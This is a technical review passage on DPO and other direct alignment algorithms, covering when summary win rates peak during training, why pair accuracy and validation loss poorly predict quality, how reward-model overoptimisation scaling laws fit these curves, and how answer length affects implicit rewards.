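Suppose quality falls once the policy has moved a certain distance, and the distance moved grows with the sum of the learning rates so far. With twice as many pairs, the peak would still come at about update 180, or 12.5% of the epoch. With the original data and half the learning rate, it would come at about update 285, or 40% of the epoch. Testing this would require changing only the dataset size, which none of these studies did.

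In a second measurement, by Nguyen and colleagues, DPO and most of the remedies they tested peaked after 30% to 40% of the data at β = 0.01. They used batches of 64 and the AdamW optimiser, with a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a 100-update warm-up and a cosine decay over two epochs. If their filtered dataset was about as large as the one in the Pythia sweep, 30% to 40% of an epoch is 430 to 575 updates, and the learning rates over those updates add up to roughly seven to ten times the total at the Pythia peak.

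The two peaks came after similar fractions of the data, despite very different amounts of optimisation. This is some evidence that how much of the data the model has seen matters more than step size, but the experiments also differ in model, optimiser, labels and judge.

Other results point towards step size. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for one epoch on the same pairs, using many combinations of learning rate and β. At 4B, the best setting finished 295 Elo points above the worst, which implies a win rate of about 85% against it. The best was 176 points above the starting model, so the worst was about 119 below it.

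The best learning rate also changed with the dataset. An epoch took about 2,031 updates on the main dataset and 469 on UltraFeedback. For models of 4B and above, the best settings on UltraFeedback used the highest learning rate in the shared grid, while lower rates worked better on the main dataset. A limit on how far the model moves during training would produce this pattern, though the datasets differ in more than size.

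The timing varies widely across other experiments. Park and colleagues found that DPO reached its best win rate on dialogue within the first 10% of an epoch. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), which mostly used β = 0.1, validation reward was slightly higher after half an epoch than after a full one.

Two experiments on narrower tasks found no early peak. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) trained a 7B model to avoid a topic it had been told not to mention. At β = 0.5, its success rate rose from 65.6% to 80.2% in the first epoch, then to 81.2% and 82.8% in the next two. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), the forecasting accuracy of two 14B models trained with LoRA at β = 0.1 levelled off only in the fourth and fifth epochs. Both studies measured success at a specific task, which could keep improving even if a judge's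 ratings of the answers fell.

### Can an early checkpoint replace a larger β?

A developer can reach a given KL by stopping a run with a large KL budget early or by finishing a run with a small one. If the two policies are equally good, stopping early is the better choice because it takes less compute, and a single curve of quality against KL describes both runs.

The top row of Rafailov and colleagues' main figure plots only the final models, and the bottom row adds intermediate checkpoints. The researchers fit curves of the same form to both rows, and the hump appears in both. This suggests that checkpoints and final models lie near a common curve. The researchers don't report a test of whether checkpoints score higher or lower than final models at equal KL. Two win rates would have to differ by more than seven points to be distinguishable from noise, so a gap of a few points could easily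 go unnoticed.

An endpoint may have improved more than a checkpoint at the quarter mark with the same KL. The checkpoint has trained on only 23,000 pairs, and with a small β the loss has weighted them nearly equally. The endpoint has trained on all 92,000, and by then DPO and IPO have shifted weight towards the pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Very early in training the difference should be small, because runs with different β start from the same model and RMSProp removes most of the effect of β on step size.

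Nguyen and colleagues liken their importance-weighting method to early stopping because the method's updates shrink as the policy moves away from the answers in the dataset. The method needs no evaluation set to decide when to stop, and it still goes through the rest of the data. At small β, its win rate rose or stayed flat late in training, while the win rates of most other methods fell.

### Why don't accuracy and loss show the peak?

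Implicit reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward, meaning that the log-ratio margin is positive. It takes very little compute because it needs no sampling or judge. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between this accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC.

IPO showed a weak positive correlation between accuracy in ranking the pairs and summary quality, but model size explained all of it. Larger models did better on both, and within each size the correlation disappeared. The researchers found much the same for the training loss, although in pretraining and instruction tuning a lower loss usually goes with a better model.

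A hump in win rate would itself weaken the correlation with accuracy. If accuracy rises steadily while win rate rises and then falls, the correlation is positive before the peak and negative after it, and the two largely cancel. Accuracy could still help locate the peak, but a developer would have to know in advance which accuracy corresponds to the best win rate. Sampling error may also hide small differences, since an accuracy measured on 256 pairs has a standard error of about three percentage points.

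Loss on held-out pairs doesn't reliably show when quality peaks. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* reports that higher evaluation losses went with better win rates during DPO training on UltraFeedback, and that stopping at the lowest loss missed the best checkpoint. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, reward was higher at the half-epoch checkpoint than at the end of the first epoch, when evaluation loss was lowest and accuracy was highest.

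Mahadik and colleagues tested whether validation loss can be used to choose among finished models. At each model size, they picked the setting with the lowest loss and scored it from 0 (the best setting in the sweep) to 1 (the worst). The average score was 0.62 on chat benchmarks and 0.50 on tests with fixed answers. A random choice would average about 0.5 if the settings' results were evenly spread. At 0.6B, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst for chat, although two judges disagreed about how to rank models of that size.

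Loss tracks quality poorly partly because β changes the scale of the loss, so the same policy has a different loss at each β. Mahadik and colleagues therefore also compared learning rates separately at each β. The rank correlation between lower loss and overall score still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes. Each setting had only one training seed, so the individual correlations are unreliable, but they are too inconsistent for loss to be a good guide to overall score.

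Accuracy on pairs like those in training may also overstate how well the implicit reward ranks other answers. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared it with separately trained reward models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. Both fitted the training data, but on five test sets that differed from that data, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and 7% at most. This modest gap can explain only part of the weak relation between accuracy and win rate.

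### Why do the preferred answers become less likely?

DPO training often lowers the policy's log-probability for both answers in a pair, though the margin can still grow if the rejected answer's falls more. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the preferred answer's decline, which can look like a fault, is largely a consequence of how developers train the reference model.

Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on preferred answers before DPO begins. Those answers then resemble samples from the reference model, so averaging the log-ratio over them gives approximately

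E[ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ] ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π), with y sampled from π_ref

This is the negative of the forward KL. It is zero at the start of training and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes, whether the change is good or bad. With the 50/50 reference model and 90/10 policy from the earlier KL example, the log-ratios are +0.59 and −1.61. Their average under the reference model is negative, even though one answer has become much more likely.

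The approximation depends on how closely the reference model matches the preferred answers. If p is the distribution that the preferred answers come from, then the average log-ratio over them is exactly

KL(p ‖ π_ref) − KL(p ‖ π)

If the reference model already matches p, the first term is zero and the average can only fall. Otherwise, the policy can move closer to p and make the preferred answers more likely. We should therefore expect a decline after thorough fine-tuning on the preferred answers, but not in every setup.

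This forward KL is the second measure of drift in the Pythia sweep, and win rate also rose and then fell as it increased. The best models therefore already assigned the preferred summaries a lower likelihood than the reference model did. A falling likelihood doesn't mean quality has peaked, although a very large fall is associated with lower quality. Developers can use this statistic to measure drift with little compute, but not to determine how much drift is too much.

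The result may not carry over to tasks with one correct response. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO settings on tool-calling tasks. Checking whether the log-ratio of the preferred response stayed positive was a better way to choose a checkpoint than using margin or accuracy. An agent that becomes less likely to make the correct tool call will probably make a wrong one, whereas a summary can lose probability to another good summary. Sixteen settings on one benchmark are limited evidence, and the sign of the log-ratio would have been a poor guide in the Pythia sweep.

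### A lower loss with a lower win rate

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give a theoretical reason for the weak link between loss and quality. They call an objective "win rate-correspondent" if every improvement in the objective also improves win rate, and they prove that DPO doesn't have this property.

The first reason is that the dataset is fixed. Suppose people prefer answer A to B and strongly prefer both to C, but the dataset compares only A with B. A policy can lower the DPO loss by ranking A and B correctly while moving most of its probability to C, which makes its answers much worse. This resembles the three-answer example in the 2024 study, except that here the loss falls as the policy gets worse.

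The second reason holds even with fresh samples and perfectly known preferences. In another of their examples, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 93% of the time. The loss compares answers from the policy with answers from the reference model, at β = 1:

| Model | Probability of A, B, C | DPO loss | Win rate against reference | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10%, 50%, 40% | 0.69 | 50.0% | 0 |
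| First policy | 60%, 7%, 33% | 0.59 | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Second policy | 56%, 43%, 1% | 0.64 | 70.8% | 0.86 |

The second policy has a higher win rate and slightly less drift, but its loss is higher. It has raised the odds of B over C by a factor of 34 relative to the reference model, while a 60% preference justifies a factor of only 1.5. The DPO loss penalises that excess because it measures how accurately the implicit reward predicts preferences. The excess doesn't lower the win rate, because B is still the better answer.

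The gap in this example is small, and the proof shows only that loss and win rate can move in opposite directions, not that they do so in a typical run. DPO's link to RLHF still holds at the minimum of the loss, but the two measures can diverge before training reaches that minimum, and every real checkpoint comes from that stage.

Zhang and Ranganath's experiments with Pythia-2.8B fit the argument. They also trained models with RLHF and related methods, which directly optimise a form of win rate. Across those settings, lower training loss did go with higher win rate, even though the objectives differed greatly.

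### Judging the checkpoints themselves

Zhang and Ranganath advise developers to choose DPO checkpoints by win rate. Developers can do this by saving checkpoints during training and judging them afterwards, as Rafailov and colleagues did. Judging five checkpoints on 256 prompts each takes 1,280 judgements, though distinguishing neighbouring checkpoints with similar win rates would take several times as many. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* therefore goes too far when it dismisses early stopping on the grounds that monitoring win rate during training is impossible.

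Judged scores from a partial run can also help in choosing β and the learning rate. Mahadik and colleagues ranked their settings by overall benchmark score after 600 updates, about 30% of the epoch, and again at the end. The table sets the rank correlation between these two rankings beside the average rank correlation between low validation loss and the chat scores:

| Qwen3 size | Low validation loss and final chat scores | Overall score at 30% and at the end |
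|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.19 | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| 8B | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| 14B | 0.47 | 0.63 |

The comparison is rough because the columns use different sets of benchmarks, but the early scores predicted the final ranking of settings better at every size. At 4B, the setting that led after 600 updates was also the best at the end of the epoch. These correlations don't show whether the winning setting had produced a better model at an earlier checkpoint.

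## How well do the scaling laws for reward models fit these curves?

A formula that describes reward-model overoptimization under reinforcement learning also fits the DAA curves well when win rate replaces gold reward. But a quadratic in d fits them about equally well, and Rafailov and colleagues did not use either curve to predict new runs. The fits therefore summarize the hump compactly, but they have not passed the tests that established the original formulas.

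### The reward-model experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by using a large reward model instead of people. This "gold" model, a 6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

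They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The policy's weights never change, but the selected answers have a new distribution, whose KL divergence from the original is log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers costs only 5.9 nats. In reinforcement learning (RL), the algorithm PPO changed the weights themselves, in most runs with no KL penalty. The gold score R followed a different formula in each case:

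Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − b·d)

RL: R(d) = d(α − b·log d)

The coefficient α controls the rise and b controls the decline. Both formulas give zero at d = 0, which is correct here because the team had shifted the gold score so that the starting policy averaged zero.

The coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's parameter count. For best-of-n, both α and b changed. For RL, one value of α worked for every proxy, and only b changed, falling as the proxy grew. Since log 1 = 0, the RL formula gives R = α at d = 1, so the RL curves for all proxies meet there and separate afterwards. The team could use these trends to predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size.

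Training the proxy on more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but the coefficients showed no clear trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A 6B policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2B policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

Gao and colleagues also tested the best-of-n formula on new data. They proposed it after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where it still held. This raised the maximum KL from about 6 to 10 nats, or from d = 2.4 to d = 3.2, so the extrapolation was shorter than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests. The RL formula, which Rafailov and colleagues later applied to DAAs, has weaker support. Gao and colleagues checked that coefficients fitted at low KL predicted scores at higher KL, but they had already seen the high-KL data when they chose the formula.

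### Where does each curve peak?

Setting the derivative of the RL formula to zero gives the peak:

α − b·log d − b = 0, so d* = exp(α/b − 1)

The curve peaks at d*, where log d* = α/b − 1, and its height there is d*(α − α + b) = b·d*. For the best-of-n formula, the peak is at α/(2b) and its height is α²/(4b).

With α = 0.10 and b = 0.04, the RL formula peaks at d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.48, a KL of about 20 nats, with a height of 0.179. If R is a gain in win rate, that is 17.9 percentage points. The peak's position is very sensitive to the ratio α/b. Lowering b to 0.03 with the same α moves the peak to d = 10.3 and raises its height to 0.31.

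Measuring distance in units of the peak, u = d/d*, removes both coefficients from the shape:

RL: R/R* = u(1 − log u)

Best-of-n: R/R* = u(2 − u)

Neither formula can therefore describe a hump with an unusually steep or gentle decline, because the peak determines the rest of the curve. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the peak distance, and the RL curve at e ≈ 2.7 times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the peak KL.

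Gao and colleagues chose the logarithm because it worked, and they also tried alternatives. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) made extrapolation much worse. A power law, d(α − b·d^γ), needed a third coefficient, and its best fits had a small γ, which makes it nearly the same as the logarithmic form.

The logarithm can't be right near the origin, where it implies an infinite slope, but this matters little in practice. The theory below implies that a win rate can't rise faster than about 0.71 per unit of d, and the example curve is steeper than that only when d is below about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

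### Why plot quality against the square root of KL?

The axis d has a basis in theory. The ideal RLHF policy tilts the reference model towards answers with a high reward r, with strength t = 1/β:

π_t(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(t·r(y)) / Z

Let μ and V be the mean and variance of the reward over the reference model's answers. For small t,

log Z ≈ tμ + t²V/2

The average reward under π_t is the derivative of log Z with respect to t, which is μ + tV, so the gain is tV. The KL divergence is t times the average reward minus log Z:

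KL ≈ t(μ + tV) − tμ − t²V/2 = t²V/2

Taking the square root gives d ≈ t·√(V/2), and eliminating t gives

reward gain ≈ d·√(2V)

The gain is proportional to d, so plotted against KL itself it would rise steeply at first and then more slowly. We can check the approximation with the earlier example, in which the reference model splits its probability 50/50 and the policy splits it 90/10. If one answer is worth 1 and the other 0, then V = 0.25 and d = 0.61, so the approximation gives a gain of 0.43. The true gain is 0.40.

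The same expression is an upper bound under broader conditions. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that no policy can gain more than √(2V·KL) if extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance V. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof for normally distributed rewards. The gain is at most KL/t + tV/2 for any t > 0, and minimizing this over t gives √(2V·KL). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also derives a limit proportional to √KL for a softened version of best-of-n sampling.

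For a score between 0 and 1, such as a win rate, the variance is at most 1/4. Pinsker's inequality, which Mroueh uses for bounded rewards, limits the gain to d/√2, or 0.71 per unit of d. The example curve gains 0.10 by d = 1. Real policies probably fall well below the bound too, because much of their KL comes from changes that don't affect the judge's score. So the theory explains the choice of axis but doesn't determine the size of α.

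Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, go further and derive the exact gain for a tilt of any strength. With λ as the weight of the KL penalty, so that t = 1/λ, it is

λ · [ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π) ]

They overstate the conflict by presenting this as disproving the √KL scaling. For a small tilt, the two divergences are nearly equal and the formula reduces to d·√(2V). For normally distributed rewards, it gives that result at every tilt strength. Their theorem shows only that some rewards don't follow the square root when the tilt is strong.

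In their experiments on a safety task and on TL;DR, best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit, while policies trained with PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, stayed well below it. Gao and colleagues had also found that RL uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and they advised against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between algorithms. So if a DAA curve and an RL curve peak at the same d, the policies at those peaks have not necessarily undergone the same amount of optimisation.

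### Does the theory predict a decline?

A tilt towards the true reward never lowers it. For a decline, the policy has to follow an imperfect reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gold gain is then a covariance, over the reference model's answers, between the gold reward and the weights exp(r/λ)/Z that the proxy r gives them. For a small tilt this becomes

gold gain ≈ c · d·√(2V_gold)

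where c is the correlation between proxy and gold reward, and V_gold is the variance of the gold reward. A poor proxy flattens the initial rise but leaves it proportional to d.

The next term in the expansion is proportional to d². It can be negative, for instance when the gold reward stops rising among the answers that the proxy scores highest. The result has the form d(α − b·d), so one would expect a quadratic in d for moderate tilts in general. None of these derivations produces the log d term.

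Gao and colleagues offer a looser interpretation of the coefficients. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation would partly select answers whose noise happened to be high. If the noise and the gold reward had equal variances, half of any increase in the proxy score would be a real gain in gold reward. The gold score would keep rising, but more slowly, and the team associates this loss with α. They attribute the decline in gold score, and hence b, mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

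This reading doesn't carry over easily to DAAs. The derivations assume that the policy optimizes one fixed reward more and more strongly, but DAA runs at β = 0.01 and β = 0.1 end with different implicit rewards. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that one α and one b describe all the runs.

### What did the fit to win rates find?

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the RL formula using GPT-4 win rates as the gold score, and called its accuracy somewhat surprising. The formula's root-mean-square error was half that of a quadratic in KL and similar to that of a quadratic in d.

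The quadratic in KL fits poorly because of its shape near zero. In terms of d, it is a·d² − c·d⁴, which starts out flat, whereas quality in these experiments rises quickly at first. The example curve reaches 56% of its peak gain by d = 1, where KL is only 5% of its value at the peak. The curve has gained 10 points by then, while a quadratic in KL with the same peak would have gained 1.7.

An invented experiment shows that this is enough to account for the reported errors. If the example curve is the truth and is measured at d = 1, 2, ..., 7, the best quadratic in KL that starts from zero has a root-mean-square error of 5.6 points, and the best quadratic in d has an error of 1.4 points. Sampling noise adds an error of about 3.1 points to each measurement. The total errors are then about 6.4 points for the quadratic in KL, 3.4 for the quadratic in d and 3.1 for the true curve. As in the published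 results, the true formula has about half the error of the quadratic in KL and almost the same error as the quadratic in d.

So a better fit than a quadratic in KL shows only that win rate rises roughly in proportion to d, or faster, near the start, and is not evidence for the logarithm.

The comparison with the quadratic in d matters more, because that quadratic is the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues. A tie between them means that the win rates can't show which of the two reward-model laws DAAs follow. With the same peak, the two curves give these gains in percentage points:

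| d | KL (nats) | Logarithmic form | Quadratic in d | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 14.5 | 12.4 | 2.0 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 17.9 | 17.9 | 0 |
| 6 | 36 | 17.0 | 15.9 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 49 | 15.5 | 12.3 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 81 | 10.9 | −0.3 | 11.2 |

Between d = 2 and d = 6, the curves are never more than about two points apart. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the study would have needed about 2,500 prompts at d = 2 and roughly 8,000 at d = 6, but it used 256. The curves are easier to distinguish far beyond the peak. At d = 9 they are 11 points apart, which even 256 prompts could detect, provided that repeated training runs gave similar results.

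The choice between the curves matters in practice past the peak. A developer who goes to twice the distance at which quality peaks would keep about 61% of the peak gain under the logarithmic form and none of it under the quadratic.

### What happens at d = 0?

Both formulas start at zero, but a win rate doesn't, because the supervised model already wins some comparisons. Gao and colleagues removed this problem by recentring the gold score. Rafailov and colleagues state the formula without an offset and don't explain how their fits treat the starting win rate.

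Suppose the supervised model wins 35% of comparisons and the best policy, at d = 5, wins 55%. One could fit the formula to the gain over 35%, or to the raw win rate. Both versions can match the peak, but they disagree almost everywhere else:

| d | Formula fitted to the gain over 35% | Formula fitted to the raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0% |
| 1 | 45% | 29% |
| 2 | 50% | 42% |
| 5 | 55% | 55% |
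| 10 | 47% | 34% |
| 13.6 | 35% | 0% |

In the raw version, a policy at d = 1 is worse than the model it started from, which makes little sense if training improves it at first. The misfit could go unnoticed if few runs end at such a small d. Anyone reusing published coefficients would need to know which version they belong to, since the two versions' predictions at d = 10 differ by 13 points.

A free constant, fitted along with α and b, can make the curve start at the wrong value. In the invented experiment with seven distances, it reduces the average error of the quadratic in d from 1.4 points to 0.3, and the two curves then differ by only 3 points at d = 9. But the quadratic achieves this by starting 5.6 points above the true value at d = 0. This is easy to correct, because measuring the starting model's win rate on enough prompts would determine the left end of the curve.

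The quadratic in KL also improves with a free constant, to an average miss of 1.2 points. Its total error would then be only slightly above the noise, so the logarithmic form could hardly have halved it. This suggests that the published quadratic had no free constant, or that the real curves rise even more sharply than the example.

At large d, the formulas keep falling without limit, but a win rate can't go below zero. In the table's gain version, the predicted win rate becomes negative at about d = 21. The worst DPO setting in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* had a win rate close to zero, and a curve that keeps falling can't describe how win rates level off there.

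One could instead fit the formula to the log-odds of winning, which have no upper or lower limit. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they equal the reward gap between the policy's answer and the comparison answer. Between win rates of 30% and 70%, the relationship between log-odds and win rate is linear to within about one percentage point, so the change would matter only for policies that win or lose nearly every time.

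### How much data supports the curves?

The main fits use the 63 final models. If each combination of loss and model size has its own curve, there are nine curves, each with two coefficients fitted to seven win rates, which makes 18 coefficients for 63 points.

Adding the intermediate checkpoints gives 35 points per curve, but they are not independent. Checkpoints from one run share a random seed, an order of training examples and possibly the same evaluation prompts, so a lucky run can raise several neighbouring points at once. A small fitting error partly reflects that these points move together. A fairer check would leave out all the checkpoints from one run, fit the curve to the rest and measure the error on that run.

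Fitting one curve to every β is also an assumption. Gao and colleagues found that in RL the gold score depended only on the KL reached, not on the KL penalty, but they warned that this could be sensitive to the training settings. Rafailov and colleagues report only one overall comparison of errors, so we can't tell whether large-β and small-β runs deviate from the curve in different directions.

The reward-model fits are called "scaling laws" partly because their coefficients followed trends across a thousandfold range of proxy sizes. The DAA study covers three sizes and gives no table of coefficients or rule for how they change with size, so its fits can't be used to predict where a 70B model would peak.

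Such a rule is also harder to interpret for a DAA, because one network is both the policy and the reward model. Gao and colleagues could change the reward model while keeping the policy fixed, and found that the reward model's size affected the decline much more than the policy's size did. The early decline of the 1B Pythia model resembles the behaviour of a small reward model more than that of a small policy, but the sweep can't separate the effects of reward model size and policy size.

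Most importantly, all the curves describe data that went into fitting them. A held-out test would be simple: fit both forms to runs with d below 6, then train new models that reach d = 9 and compare. Gao and colleagues' work suggests another. They considered k rounds of RL, each covering a distance d/k and each with a reward model trained on fresh labels. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the gold score becomes

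R(d) = d(α − b·log d + b·log k)

Maximising this as before moves the peak to k·d* and multiplies its height by k, so two rounds would double both. Gao and colleagues expected this scaling to fail beyond some number of rounds, and it would soon predict win rates above 100%. Online DPO tends to reach higher peaks than training on fixed pairs, so the predicted direction is right. A DAA experiment with a set number of rounds could test the predicted size of the increase.

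### Do later studies support the formula?

Nguyen and colleagues drew the same type of curve through win rates for DPO, their importance-weighted version and several other remedies, on TL;DR and Anthropic's conversations. By eye, the curves follow the rise and fall, but the paper reports neither coefficients nor fitting errors and doesn't compare the formula with an alternative. With only three values of β per method, a curve with two coefficients would probably fit well even if the formula were wrong. The KL estimator printed in the paper also has an inverted ratio, and if the code has the same error, the horizontal axis is wrong.

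The formula also fits humps plotted against quantities other than KL. In *RePO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a hinge-type loss that has no reference model. The loss has one setting, γ, which is the margin at which a pair stops contributing to training. As γ rose from 0 to 1, win rates on AlpacaEval 2 first improved and then declined. The researchers fitted Gao and colleagues' formula to results from six values of γ, using the average margin between preferred and rejected answers as the horizontal axis, and judged the fit accurate. Rafailov and colleagues plotted curves of the same form against the square root of the forward KL.

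The formula fits the curves on three different axes, so it is probably just a convenient description of a smooth, lopsided hump. It may still be right for KL, but a good fit is weak evidence about why quality declines.

The most ambitious attempt at a new law comes from Aouad and colleagues, who asked how the useful KL budget depends on the number of preference pairs, M. Gao and colleagues had found no clean answer. In the new model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed reward, and a fraction p of all answers is suitable for any given prompt. The data can only help to choose among answers that appear in it, and M pairs contain at most 2M answers. This adds a second ceiling to the one from KL:

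gain ≤ √( 2V · min{ KL, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Raising the KL above log(1 + 2pM) brings no further benefit. For the 92,000 pairs in the Pythia sweep, this limit is about 12 nats, or d = 3.5, even with p = 1. Doubling the data would raise it by only 0.7 nats. These figures assume that all of the KL goes towards better answers. A real policy could peak later if some of its KL doesn't improve its answers, so the figures don't predict where DPO should peak.

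To test the dependence on M, the team used a 70B gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the 0.6B proxies, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

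A line in log M, however, explained 99.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%, and over that range it is nearly a linear function of log M. With noisy labels, log M fitted the 0.6B proxies slightly better. For the larger proxies, which were trained on noiseless labels, √(log M) was the better fit. All the lines also had a free constant that isn't in the theory. As with the DAA curves, the data are enough to rule out clearly wrong shapes, but it is hard to use them to distinguish similar ones.

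For DAAs, the result is suggestive at most. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an idealised tilt of the reference model's samples, and they leave trained policies to future work. Their formula also levels off where the measured curves fall. It limits what the best possible policy could gain from the data, but does not estimate how much a policy loses when it is optimised too far.

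## Does quality fall because answers grow longer?

Longer answers probably don't cause the hump in summarisation quality, although they explain some of the changes in DPO models. DPO roughly doubled the length of a Pythia model's answers, and a length penalty largely prevented this. With the penalty, win rates on TL;DR still rose and then fell. Judges also tend to favour long answers, so added length is more likely to hide a decline than to create one.

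### From three extra tokens to twice the length

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on TL;DR and on Anthropic's dialogue data, at β = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled 256 answers from each model. In both datasets, people had preferred answers that were slightly longer on average:

| Dataset | Preferred answers, mean tokens (standard deviation) | Rejected answers, mean tokens (standard deviation) |
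|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 37.9 (13.9) | 35.2 (13.4) |
| Anthropic dialogue | 79.6 (74.0) | 75.7 (73.3) |

The DPO models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and they got longer as β shrank.

The formula for the ideal RLHF policy makes such a large effect from a gap of three or four tokens less surprising. Suppose that the TL;DR labels depended on length alone and that summary lengths followed a bell curve. The length gap between the two summaries in a pair would have a mean of 2.7 tokens and, if their lengths were independent, a variance of 13.9² + 13.4² ≈ 373. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward would then be 2 × 2.7/373 ≈ 0.0145 per token. With this weak preference, the longer summary would win only about 56% of the time.

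The ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), however, so a small β amplifies a weak preference. The average length shifts by 0.0145/β times the variance of the reference model's lengths. If the reference model writes summaries like the preferred ones, that variance is about 193:

| β | Shift in mean length (tokens) | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 44 |
| 0.1 | 28 | 66 |
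| 0.05 | 56 | 94 |

Answer lengths would therefore double somewhere between β = 0.1 and β = 0.05. This is close to the measured result partly by luck, since real training runs stop before the optimum and a bell curve describes the longest answers poorly. But the calculation shows that DPO can produce much longer answers just by optimizing its objective.

A few very long answers can also raise the average. The models could write up to 512 tokens, so if 8% of summaries ran to that limit, the mean would double from 38 to 76 even if the rest stayed the same length. A judge would probably reject such summaries because they ramble or repeat themselves. Park and colleagues describe the lengths as far outside the range in the data, but they don't give a median for the DPO answers, which would help show whether most answers grew longer or only a few did.

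### Does the implicit reward favour length?

Another explanation, from Park and colleagues, is that the implicit reward goes wrong on answers unlike those in the data. They took models trained at β = 0.1 and compared each answer's implicit reward with its length. They found little or no correlation on the dataset's own answers, or a negative one when they had applied a strong length penalty. On answers sampled from the trained policies, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in reward.

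Some of this contrast would appear even if training had never rewarded length. The log-ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens. When the policy samples a token, its expected contribution to that sum is the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's next-token distributions, which can't be negative. Longer samples therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards.

This effect can be large. For a hypothetical policy whose answers average 80 tokens with a standard deviation of 40, and whose drift is the same at every token, length would explain 33% of the variance in reward at a drift of 0.05 nats per token and 50% at 0.1, without any learned preference for long answers. This calculation assumes small drifts, for which the variance of a log-ratio is about twice its mean. The measured 30% to 46% is in the same range.

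The results on the dataset's answers may be better evidence of a real length preference. If those answers resemble samples from the reference model, each token lowers the log-ratio on average, so longer answers should have lower implicit rewards. For models without a strong penalty, the correlation was close to zero. A learned preference for length could have cancelled the expected negative correlation, although the dataset's answers may also differ from the reference model's samples in other ways.

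Rafailov and colleagues extended this analysis to three model sizes, regressing log-ratio on length separately for each size and checkpoint. Length explained much more of the variance for the 1B model than for the 2.8B and 6.9B models. They also report a stronger relationship "under a smaller budget". A small budget must mean a large β and little drift here, because the figure's caption describes a small model and a small KL budget as two forms of limited capacity. Some of the paper's other captions instead use a low KL budget to mean a small β.

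So length explained the largest share of the implicit reward in the policies that had drifted least. This is compatible with answers being longest at small β, because a policy that has drifted far can write long answers while its log-ratios vary mostly for other reasons.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies on simple features such as length first. The automatic accumulation of log-ratios could also explain the 1B result, because that model reached a much higher KL. It can't easily explain the trend with KL budget, since in the invented example the share explained by length rises with drift, so that trend supports their hypothesis more strongly. Their regression formula has no constant term, which leaves some doubt about how explained variance was measured. In such cases, some software measures it from zero and some from the mean,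 and the results can differ a good deal.

### The length-penalised loss

To discourage long answers, Park and colleagues subtract a cost of α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective:

E[r(y) − α|y|] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The ideal policy has the same form as before, with the penalised reward in the exponent:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − α|y|)/β) / Z

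Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + α|y| + β · log Z

The Z terms cancel between two answers to the same prompt, which leaves the length-penalised DPO loss:

−log σ( βρ + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) )

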